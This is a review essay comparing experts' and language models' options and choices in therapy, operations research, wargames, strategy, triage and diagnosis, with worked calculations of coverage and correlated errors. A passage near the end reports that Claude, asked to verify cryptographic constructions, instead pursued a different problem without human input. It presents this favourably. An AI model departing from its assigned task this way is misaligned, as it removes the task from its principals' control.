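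## What studies find when people's and models' options are compared

A fair test would give experienced engineers and a current language model the same failing database, ask both for repairs, and have someone score the repairs without knowing who suggested them. Few studies have done all of this. Some compared models with members of the public, and others gave the models a fixed list of options, so they didn't test option generation. Only one of the studies below scored people's and models' solutions by the same independent measure.

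### Lists from ordinary people

The most direct comparison is a one-page conference abstract, *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024). It compares series of options written by people with series from GPT-3 and GPT-4, using similarity in meaning to trace how each series moved between clusters of related ideas.

In the list of six database repairs, for instance, rolling back the release comes between repairs that run the database somewhere else. The list returns to that kind of repair with the larger machine.

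GPT-3 often returned to earlier clusters, whereas people moved more linearly. GPT-4 returned less often than people and spent less time in each cluster. Because the two models differed from people in opposite directions, the results don't suggest one typical way that models work through options.

The abstract doesn't say who the people were, how many took part or how the researchers prompted the models. Phillips also worked on the earlier study in which members of the public listed actions for everyday problems, so the participants here were probably lay people too. There are no quality scores, so it's unclear which pattern is better. Both models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

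Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, compared the actions that people and models suggested in response to 106 requests for advice on Reddit. They extracted every separate action that commenters suggested, an average of 14 per request. They then had three small open models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, list as many actions as they could for the same requests.

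The models reproduced only 1.6% to 4.3% of the commenters' actions, or at best about one action for every two requests. They did slightly better on the actions that the person asking had taken or promised to take (2.1% to 6.5%). The models' actions that matched nothing in the comments outnumbered all the actions the commenters had suggested.

The matching rule explains part of the gap. Two actions counted as the same only if they agreed in content, order, conditions and the people involved. In the researchers' example of an office worker who ate a colleague's cookie by mistake, "tell the colleague" and "tell the colleague and HR" are different actions. Even when two annotators extracted actions from the same comments on 15 requests, an average of 36% of the actions appeared on only one annotator's list. The models agreed with the commenters far less than the annotators agreed with each other,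 but the models had to generate actions rather than extract them from comments.

The study also lacks the most useful baseline, the overlap between one commenter's ideas and everyone else's. Most commenters probably suggest only one or two things, so any one of them would also miss most of a list of 14. Gettys's students, taken individually, also missed most of their pooled list.

Two annotators judged a sample of 327 of the models' actions to be mostly useful, though they agreed only moderately. The models may therefore have missed some worthwhile ideas but added others. The researchers excluded requests that needed specialist knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how a model's list would compare with a practitioner's.

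### Practitioners with their own answers

Two studies from 2026 compared recent models with practitioners who had produced their own solutions. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied ruptures, moments when the relationship between therapist and client becomes strained. They wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot acting as therapist. In one, the client describes a fight with her sister but calls it hilarious and adds smiley emojis.

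Twenty-two clinicians and trainees, all with at least two years of clinical or supervised experience, worked through seven conversations each. They named the type of rupture and described how they would respond, then rated responses from ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

The models' responses averaged 2.99 across 462 ratings. Several clinicians considered them reasonable first moves that acknowledged the problem and didn't make it worse. Clinicians complained most often that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. The models also tended to assume what the client felt instead of asking, and one clinician noticed a response that kept pushing when the client clearly wanted to explain the background. The clinicians said they would work more slowly themselves. They would usually acknowledge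 the client's feelings, ask open questions, explain their reasons and adjust the plan with the client.

The task produced some of this contrast. Clinicians could describe a sequence of steps, but each model wrote only the next message, and one message can't complete a repair that takes several exchanges. Nobody rated the clinicians' own answers, so there is no human score to compare with the 2.99. The clinicians also knew they were rating a model's work, and eight of them viewed AI in counselling negatively, while five viewed it positively. Some thought the models acknowledged feelings well, but others thought those same attempts failed.

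Lee and colleagues concluded that the models used a narrower set of strategies than the clinicians. Each model had to pick one of ten strategies from a clinical manual for each conversation, while the 22 clinicians answered freely and the researchers coded each answer under one or more of the ten. Across the 21 conversations, ChatGPT and Gemini each used five strategies, Claude used eight, and the clinicians together used all ten. But 22 people who can each name several strategies will almost inevitably cover more of a short list than a model that can name only one at a time. Gemini's repetition is better evidence of narrowness. It chose to change the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations, although it could have picked any of the ten strategies each time.

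All three models identified the intended type of rupture, out of six, in every conversation, while the clinicians did so 73% of the time. But the researchers had written the conversations from the manual's definitions, and clinicians who knew the manual well chose the intended type more often than those who didn't (80% against 64%). Years of experience made no clear difference. All seven clinicians who saw one of the conversations chose the same "wrong" type, which suggests that the conversation was ambiguous.

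In the RPD model, experienced people who recognize a situation also think of a workable action. The language models labeled situations accurately, but clinicians did not rate their responses highly. A language model's correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the action it proposes is good.

In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored solutions from both experts and models on 31 operations research tasks taken from paid projects. Operations research uses mathematics to make practical decisions, such as which orders to run on which production line. The researchers gave 11 recent models the original requirements and data. The models worked as software agents and could question a simulated client. Each task had one human solution, which experts had produced during the original project and the client had accepted.

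The researchers recorded the techniques in one final solution per model for each task:

| Technique in the final solution | Agents | Experts | Expert solutions, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% | 29 |
| Rules that build a solution step by step | 29.6% | 19.4% | 6 |
| Explicit enumeration | 12.3% | 3.2% | 1 |
| Splitting the problem into smaller ones | 23.2% | 41.9% | 13 |
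| Narrowing the range of solutions to search | 27.3% | 45.2% | 14 |
| A substitute goal that guides the search | 26.4% | 38.7% | 12 |

A general-purpose solver is software that searches for the best solution given a goal and a set of constraints. Explicit enumeration generates a set of candidates and checks each one. It is simple, but the number of candidates can grow very quickly. Twenty orders can form about a million different batches, and forty about a trillion. The experts more often organised the search, for example by planning a few hours at a time and carrying the result forward.

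The difference in enumeration is the least certain, because the experts' 3.2% comes from a single task. If experts used enumeration as often as the agents did, about four of their 31 solutions would contain it. By a rough calculation, chance would produce one or none about 9% of the time. The differences in splitting the problem and narrowing the search are more certain because they involve 13 and 14 expert solutions. All these figures cover only the final programs, so the experts may have considered enumeration often and rejected it.

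Hidden programs checked whether each solution met the client's constraints and recalculated how good it was. Depending on the model, solutions met every constraint in 45% to 88% of runs, and those that did averaged 97% to 101% of the quality of the experts' solutions. The best overall score, which counts a failed solution as zero, was 0.87 on a scale where the experts' solutions score 1. The experts' solutions are a demanding standard because they include only work that clients had accepted, from projects that lasted 4.7 months on average.

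Those scores come from agents running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run software. When the researchers switched to a similar program, Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.85 to 0.94 and GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 0.63 to 0.34. The software around a model can therefore account for part of an apparent difference between people and the model.

Using an expert's techniques did not guarantee good results. GLM-5.3-Flash narrowed the search almost as often as the experts did (42% against 45%), but its solutions met the constraints in only 63% of runs in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues did not report whether solutions that used enumeration scored worse than the rest, so the agents' different choice of techniques may have lowered their scores a lot or not at all.

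Many failures came from getting the client's problem wrong. Faulty implementation was the most common kind of error for only two of the 11 models. The agents asked 87% to 98% of their questions before they had written any code to solve the problem. For some models, the few questions they asked later were more likely to resolve a specific difficulty. A fire officer whose expectations prove wrong looks for more information, but the agents seldom did the equivalent. Wang and colleagues did not report when the human experts asked their questions, though, so the experts may also have asked most of theirs early.

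### Choices from a fixed menu

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested far more experts, but only on choosing between actions. In their study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Over two rounds, the teams chose which of 21 actions to recommend to the US president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

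The researchers compared how often human and simulated teams chose each action. They found no significant difference for 16 of the 21 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, therefore resembled the experts most, although with only 48 human teams, some real differences probably went undetected. In the first round, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. In the second round, they chose more often to increase defence production at home.

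Each model had to imitate a whole team, including its discussion, so the results show how well the models imitated experts, which may differ from what the models themselves would have advised. Simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices. Longer simulated discussions led to more actions and more aggressive ones. The researchers had designed the game to have no best action, so they couldn't say whose choices were better.

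A later study, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), showed how much a model's aggression can depend on its settings. It used a different wargame, in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. The model chose from 27 actions, each scored by how much it escalated the conflict.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
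|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about balancing its aims against the risk of a hostile reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

No people played this game, and the score ignored whether a country achieved its aims. A country that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. One would also expect a model to escalate less after writing about de-escalation. Still, adding a couple of sentences to the prompt more than halved the score. Studies that find models more aggressive than experts therefore need to specify the prompt and the temperature.

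Some of the models' preferences in business strategy were much harder to change. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave seven models seven business dilemmas, each with two possible strategies, and ran each dilemma 50 times per model. The models overwhelmingly preferred offering something distinctive to competing on cost. They also favoured using AI to support workers over replacing them, and long-term results over short-term ones. The researchers called this tendency to recommend fashionable ideas whatever the situation "trendslop".

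The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT alone with different prompts. In the dilemmas about distinctiveness and about replacing workers, no prompt change reduced the share of fashionable answers by 2% or more. In the other five, prompts shifted the share by 22% on average, mainly because ChatGPT's answer depended on which strategy came first in the question. Describing the company shifted the share by 11% on average. ChatGPT's answers depended somewhat on the company's situation, but the order of the two strategies seems to have mattered at least as much.

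The researchers supplied both strategies, so this isn't evidence about which options models generate on their own. When they let ChatGPT answer without having to choose between them, it frequently recommended doing both, which they considered likely to fail.

Romasanta and colleagues did not give the same dilemmas to managers, who might have made similar choices because they read much of the same business writing that the models learned from. The researchers also did not score whether competing on cost would have suited a particular company better. They advise managers to use models to expand their options and to make the choice themselves. That may well be good advice, but the experiments tested only the models' choices.

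### Prompts that imitate expert reasoning

If experts do well by recognising situations, instructing a model to do the same might improve its answers. Kopka and Feufel tested this in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, published in April 2026. They used 45 symptom descriptions that patients had posted online. Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, had to decide whether each person needed emergency care, a non-urgent appointment or only self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case.

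The plain prompt asked only for the answer. A second prompt asked for the steps of the RPD model, from matching the case to a typical one through to mentally simulating the usual decision. A third used data-frame theory, a related account in which people form an explanation of a situation and revise it when new information doesn't fit. Each language model answered every case ten times with each prompt.

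| Correct answer | Cases | Plain prompt | RPD prompt | Data-frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 2 | 100% | At least 98% | At least 98% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 30 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care | 13 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| All cases | 45 | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Nearly all the improvement was in the self-care cases. The models usually erred by recommending more urgent care than people needed, and the two expert-style prompts made them somewhat less cautious. But always recommending a non-urgent appointment would have given an overall accuracy of 66.7%, about the same as the models achieved with either expert-style prompt, though it would have got both emergencies wrong.

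It is also unclear how much the theories contributed. Both expert-style prompts required a written analysis before the answer, and the plain prompt did not. Kopka and Feufel argued that the written analysis couldn't fully explain the improvement, because models that already reason before answering improved too. But by their figures, the RPD prompt raised accuracy by an average of about 6 percentage points in models without built-in reasoning and less than 3 in models with it. In their statistical analysis, which compares odds instead of percentage points, the effect was larger in the reasoning models. The RPD and data-frame prompts also gave similar results despite using different theories. A prompt requiring a careful analysis without either theory would have been a useful control.

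GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, showed no clear improvement, so a prompt that helps one version of a model may not help the next. It almost never recommended self-care with any of the prompts, and with the plain prompt it was less accurate than every older model except GPT-4.1 mini.

One of the results is closer to option generation. The right answer appeared at least once in ten attempts in 73% of cases with the plain prompt and 82% with the RPD prompt. An expert-style prompt may make a good option more likely to appear somewhere in a set of answers. But there were only three possible answers, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with an open-ended question, such as how to repair a database.

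Other attempts to make models resemble people or experts had less effect. When Kostiuk and colleagues showed their models five or ten example requests with the actions people had suggested, the share of commenters' actions that the models reproduced rose from 1.6–3.8% to 3.3–4.3%. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, changing the simulated players' professional backgrounds made no significant difference. Telling ChatGPT that it was the manager did not remove the preferences Romasanta and colleagues found.

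Elbaum and Panter's instructions about what to think through had a much larger effect. Telling a model what to consider may change its answers more than giving it a role, but this conclusion is tentative because the studies used very different models and tasks. For the failing database, asking the model to check which regular jobs run in the evening would probably improve the list more than asking it to answer like a senior engineer.

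### Which differences recur

| Domain and study | People compared | Models | Main finding | Independent quality score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended problems (Dracheva and Phillips) | Not stated, probably lay people | GPT-3, GPT-4 | GPT-3 returned to earlier ideas; GPT-4 moved on sooner than people | No |
| Everyday advice (Kostiuk and colleagues) | Reddit users | Three small open models | Models reproduced 1.6% to 4.3% of people's actions | For a sample of the models' actions only |
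| Strained therapy conversations (Lee and colleagues) | 22 clinicians and trainees | ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 | Models repeated strategies and offered solutions too early | No; the same clinicians rated the models' answers |
| Operations research (Wang and colleagues) | Experts, one accepted solution per task | 11 models from 2026 | Agents used solvers less and enumeration more | Yes, for both sides |
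| Wargame (Lamparth and colleagues) | 214 national security experts | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Models matched experts' choices on 9 to 16 of 21 actions | No |
| Escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | None | Mistral-7B | Prompt and temperature changed escalation by up to 57% | No |
| Business strategy (Romasanta and colleagues) | None | Seven models, including GPT-5 | Models favoured fashionable strategies | No |
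| Care-seeking advice (Kopka and Feufel) | None; two physicians set the answers | Ten OpenAI models | Expert-style prompts raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points | Yes, for models only |

In three of these studies, models tended to make the same choices. Gemini kept choosing the same therapeutic strategy, different models favoured the same business strategies, and simulated security advisers agreed with one another regardless of their supposed personalities. This fits separate evidence that models give similar answers. But the models in all three studies chose from options they were given, so it is less certain that they also repeat themselves when generating options for a practitioner's problem.

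Recent models also seem to decide too early what the situation is. Clinicians criticised them for offering solutions before finding out what the client felt, and the operations research agents asked nearly all their questions before trying to solve anything. Experienced fire officers put much of their effort into working out what is happening, so this may be an important difference. The evidence is indirect, because the models were prompted to write only one therapy message and there is no record of when the operations researchers questioned their clients.

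Differences in boldness are much less consistent. The models were too cautious about symptoms but could be more aggressive than experts in the wargame. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that the prompt and settings account for much of this variation, and GPT-5.2's failure to recommend self-care shows that a new model version can also change how bold the options are.

The difference in how people and models move through a list of ideas may apply only to older models, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 already differed from each other. The low overlap between models' and Reddit users' suggestions comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from a strict matching rule.

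The operations research study provides the best evidence about quality. Its agents often failed to meet the client's constraints. When they did meet them, their solutions were on average about as good as the experts', even though the agents used a different mix of techniques. A reviewer who rejected every solution that an expert would have built differently could have thrown out some very good ones.

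## When a difference is an error and when it is useful

The engineer with the failing database had not thought of repairing the storage volume until the model listed it. An expert reviewing such an option can reject it, adopt it or spend time checking it. The right choice depends on why the expert had not thought of it, and there are two opposing views on that.

### Two readings of an unfamiliar option

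One reading is that the option is suspect. Experienced people rule out many actions too quickly to notice, so their short list may already be heavily screened. The engineer knows which repairs have gone wrong on this system before and what the company will tolerate. The model has none of this information unless somebody put it in the prompt, and it can describe an unworkable repair as fluently as a good one. Bad options also outnumber good ones in most situations, as they did among the legal moves in the early chess experiment. There is usually a reason why someone who has run a database for years never takes a particular action on it.

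A difference can also mean that the expert's list is too narrow. Chess masters missed a short win because a familiar one came to mind first, and the curriculum advisors' lists included the right subject only about half the time. If an option never occurred to the expert, its absence from the list is not evidence against it. Only options the expert hadn't thought of add to the set, so a reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar rejects every new option the model could contribute.

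The two readings disagree mainly about how likely it is that the expert considered the option. Suppose that 30% of the options a model offers are good, and that the expert lists every good option that comes to mind and no bad ones. Let *c* be the probability that any given option comes to the expert's mind. The probability that an option is good, given that the expert didn't list it, is

*0.3 × (1 − c) / (0.3 × (1 − c) + 0.7)*

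The unlisted option has a 4% chance of being good if *c* is 0.9 and a 26% chance if *c* is 0.2, which is almost as high as before anyone looked at the expert's list. Both figures are probably a little low because real experts also reject some good options, as the chess specialists did when a plan that had just failed became correct again.

### Coverage and selection

Adding the model's options to the expert's helps only if the reviewer chooses well. Coverage is the probability that the set of options contains the best one available. Selection accuracy is the probability that the reviewer picks the best option when it is in the set. The chance of ending up with the best option is coverage multiplied by selection accuracy.

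Suppose the expert's set has a coverage of 0.7 and the model's has 0.6. If their omissions are independent, the model finds 60% of what the expert misses, and the combined coverage is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88. If the two tend to miss the same things, the model may find only 20% of what the expert misses, which would make the combined coverage 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76.

An expert who picks the best of their own options 95% of the time ends up with the best available option 66.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.95). Dividing 0.665 by the combined coverage gives the selection accuracy at which the larger set is no better than the expert alone:

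| Option set | Coverage | Selection accuracy that gives 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Combined, independent omissions | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Combined, mostly shared omissions | 0.76 | 0.875 |

If the expert reviewer and the model miss options independently, the expert can become much worse at choosing and still find the best option more often. A much smaller drop in selection accuracy would cancel the gain if they mostly miss the same options. Some drop seems likely, because the expert knows less about unfamiliar options and has more options to compare. The calculation is also strict, since it counts choosing an option nearly as good as the best one as a failure.

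*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of high coverage with poor selection. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The majority vote therefore selected the correct answer on about 86% of the questions where at least one model had given it. Matching the best model would have required 92%.

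The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four possible answers, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. Anyone can achieve high coverage by listing enough options, but the reviewer then has to do nearly all the work of picking the right one.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Comparing the expert's and the model's first choices is also informative. Suppose each problem has one right answer, which the expert gives 80% of the time and the model 70% of the time. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give different answers half the time. In the second column, their accuracy is the same, but they are wrong together twice as often and usually make the same mistake.

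| Out of 100 problems | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 62 |
| Only the expert right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 8 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 9 |

If their errors are independent, the expert and the model agree on 59 problems and are right on 56 of them, or 95%. When they disagree, the expert is right 59% of the time, the model 34% and neither 7%. Disagreement should therefore make the expert much less confident than usual, even though the expert is still more likely to be right than the model. If the model were more accurate by the same margin, these odds would be reversed.

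Shared errors make both agreement and disagreement less informative. When the expert and the model agree, they are now right only 87% of the time. They disagree less often, and when they do, the model is right only 28% of the time. The expert still makes 20 mistakes, but disagreement flags only 11 of them, compared with 17 when errors are independent.

Two different repairs may both fix a failing database, so an expert and a model can disagree without either being wrong. Their agreement is less reassuring when both have settled for the same adequate repair and missed a better one.

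Errors seem to be shared most between models. On the Colombian law questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A second model's approval may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is right, even as each model improves.

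People and models can also be wrong on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before they adopt a model. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues rightly conclude that the hospital can't count on independence. But the model is still right in most of the cases clinicians get wrong (8.0 of 9.5 percentage points), so it could catch most of their mistakes.

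Agreement also means little if one partner has seen the other's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a diagnostic system with 70 clinicians. According to Amoei and colleagues, in a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, the model's list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

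### Physicians and models on the same cases

The best test of whether people and models miss different things comes from medicine. A diagnosis is a hypothesis about causes rather than an option, but coverage works the same way for both. For *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 responses from physicians, more than half of whom were residents (doctors still in training). They gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

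Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. The models listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases, depending on the model. The models failed to list it in 34% to 54% of all cases, and individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

These figures imply that adding one model's list to a physician's raised coverage from 51% to between 66% and 76%. If physicians and models had missed diagnoses independently, combined coverage would have been about 74% to 83%. They therefore missed the same diagnoses more often than chance would predict, but each also found many that the other had missed.

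Groups of five physicians missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, which left less for a model to add. The models found the diagnosis in 17% to 32% of those cases, close to the one-fifth in the pessimistic calculation above. A model's list probably helps a team that has already pooled its ideas much less than it helps somebody working alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they always had to give five diagnoses, whereas a physician could stop after one. Physicians may have considered some of the diagnoses they "missed" and left them out. The models are also several generations old, and current ones would presumably miss fewer diagnoses.

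Zöller and colleagues also combined the lists into a single ranking. They gave each diagnosis points for its position on each list, with more weight for sources that had been more accurate on other cases. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Combining lists helped because correct diagnoses tended to appear on several of them, while wrong ones differed from list to list. When both were wrong, a physician and a model put the same diagnosis first less often than two models did.

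This is strong evidence of complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together decide better than either would alone. But a formula selected the diagnoses, and no physician had to choose between their own diagnosis and the model's. Zöller and colleagues also warned that their gains were probably an upper bound on what to expect in practice, because the platform's editors may have left out many simple, common cases.

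### Whether people choose well from the larger set

People often fail to get the full benefit when they do the selecting. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference in units of standard deviation) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

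Combining people and AI worked better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrated this with two tasks from one earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

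| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If errors were independent, the participant, the AI or both would have been right about 95% of the time for the birds and 88% for the reviews. In those cases, participants would have chosen the right answer about 95% of the time for the birds, above the 85% they needed to beat their own unaided score. For the reviews, they would have done so about 79% of the time, below the 83% they needed to match the AI. The reviews left plenty of room for improvement, but participants could not reliably tell which answer to believe.

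About 85% of the results in that analysis came from choices between fixed answers, and most of the AI systems were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), and both differences were similar in size to the earlier ones. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. But the two analyses shared almost no studies, which makes the general pattern more convincing.

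In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. A person and a model could divide the work this way if the person supplied local facts and the model listed possible repairs.

Access to a language model helped clinicians little in one medical trial and more in another. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access failed to use much of what it could offer. In a more recent trial, Everett and colleagues had the clinician and the model assess each case separately, then had the model set out where they agreed and disagreed.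 Clinicians reached 85% and 82% accuracy in two versions of this procedure, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The procedure clearly helped the clinicians, but these figures don't show whether they did better than the model would have alone.

People keep many of their mistakes even after a clear disagreement. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then saw an AI agent's suggestions. When a physician's diagnosis was wrong and differed from the agent's, the physician corrected it 35% to 47% of the time. Some of the agent's suggestions were also wrong, so accepting them all would not have corrected every mistake. Physicians also replaced some correct diagnoses with wrong suggestions.

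A person and a machine can instead answer independently, with a second person deciding only if they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on six existing datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, geopolitical forecasting and criminal rearrest. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2 to 10 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone. Only one of the six machines was a language model, and every choice was between two answers.

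Such results make it important to know whether the expert or the model is currently stronger, which can change quickly. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. When a model leads by that much, an expert who vetoes its unfamiliar answers will usually make the result worse. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an argument that AI alone may soon do better at five basic tasks than AI and physicians working together under the physicians' control. Two of the argument's four proponents have commercial interests in autonomous care, but the meta-analyses suggest that it should be taken seriously.

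### A mathematical option that experts had reason to doubt

In one clear case from mathematics, a model found something that experts had not produced but could check. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of only slight improvements, many researchers worked from the hypothesis that nobody could lower either exponent.

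Researchers also used the two hypotheses to screen other ideas. They had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into a problem about finding triangles in networks, so a much faster method for the triangle problem would have made 3SUM and APSP faster to solve too. Almost everyone expected 3SUM and APSP to be hard, which seemed a good reason to expect that no such method existed. In June 2026, *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* (Pant and Williams, 2026) still started from the premise that simple enumeration was essentially optimal for several triangle problems if the popular conjectures held.

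A few months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. It presented a faster method for triangle problems in which one group of points is much smaller than the other two. Slightly modified versions of the known conversions then lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. But the lower exponent disproves an assumption on which researchers had based many other results.

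An Anthropic employee asked the company's model Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead developed the faster method, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input.

The successful idea was close to one that experts had already tried. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the triangle problem amounts to finding certain entries in the product of two matrices. Claude's method starts from a 1982 algorithm that computes the whole product and removes the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, using a different set of algebraic identities. The older identity behind the 1982 algorithm had the right properties.

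Both readings partly fit this case. The experts had good evidence that most approaches of this kind would fail, and they were right about the ones they tried. But neither that evidence nor the general belief that the problem was hard ruled out the version that worked.

The unfamiliar option was useful because experts could check it without trusting its source. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked through the method, simplified it and strengthened it. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within weeks. When the question is whether a proof is valid, a proof checker brings selection accuracy close to 100%, so a model can offer many bad proofs and still be useful.

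This is a single success, and it doesn't show how many failed ideas models produce for each one that works. But a reliable check makes even a low success rate worthwhile. Suppose the expert's repair is worth 6, and an unfamiliar repair has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. Adopting the unfamiliar repair unchecked is worth 1 on average. If a test shows whether it works, the engineer can use it when it passes and use the expert's repair when it fails. That is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 on average, or 0.4 more than always using the expert's repair, so the test is worth running if it takes resources worth less than 0.4.

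### When outcomes arrive late or never

Many decisions have nothing like a proof checker. A company that chooses a strategy may wait years for the result, and even then it can't see what the other strategy would have achieved. An employer who rejects a job applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Experts may therefore repeatedly reject a good type of option without discovering the mistake.

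Slow or missing feedback weakens the case for relying on the expert's screening, because the expert has had less chance to learn which options fail, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition are only partly met. It also weakens the case for the model's option, because nobody can readily tell whether that option is better. The models Romasanta and colleagues studied strongly favoured fashionable business strategies, and a manager could follow that advice for years without learning whether it was right for the company.

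Some evidence suggests that feedback helps people use AI well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), although the uncertainty range for this estimate included zero. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

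This may also partly explain why results look better in diagnostic cases than they would in practice. The physicians on the platform that Zöller and colleagues studied saw the accepted answer as soon as they submitted their own. In a hospital, a patient may recover without anybody confirming the diagnosis.

### Features that favour each reading

The strength of each reading depends on features that a reviewer can often check before deciding:

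| Feature | The expert's screening deserves more weight when | The model's option deserves a closer look when |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | A test would be slow, costly or unreliable | A cheap test would show whether the option works |
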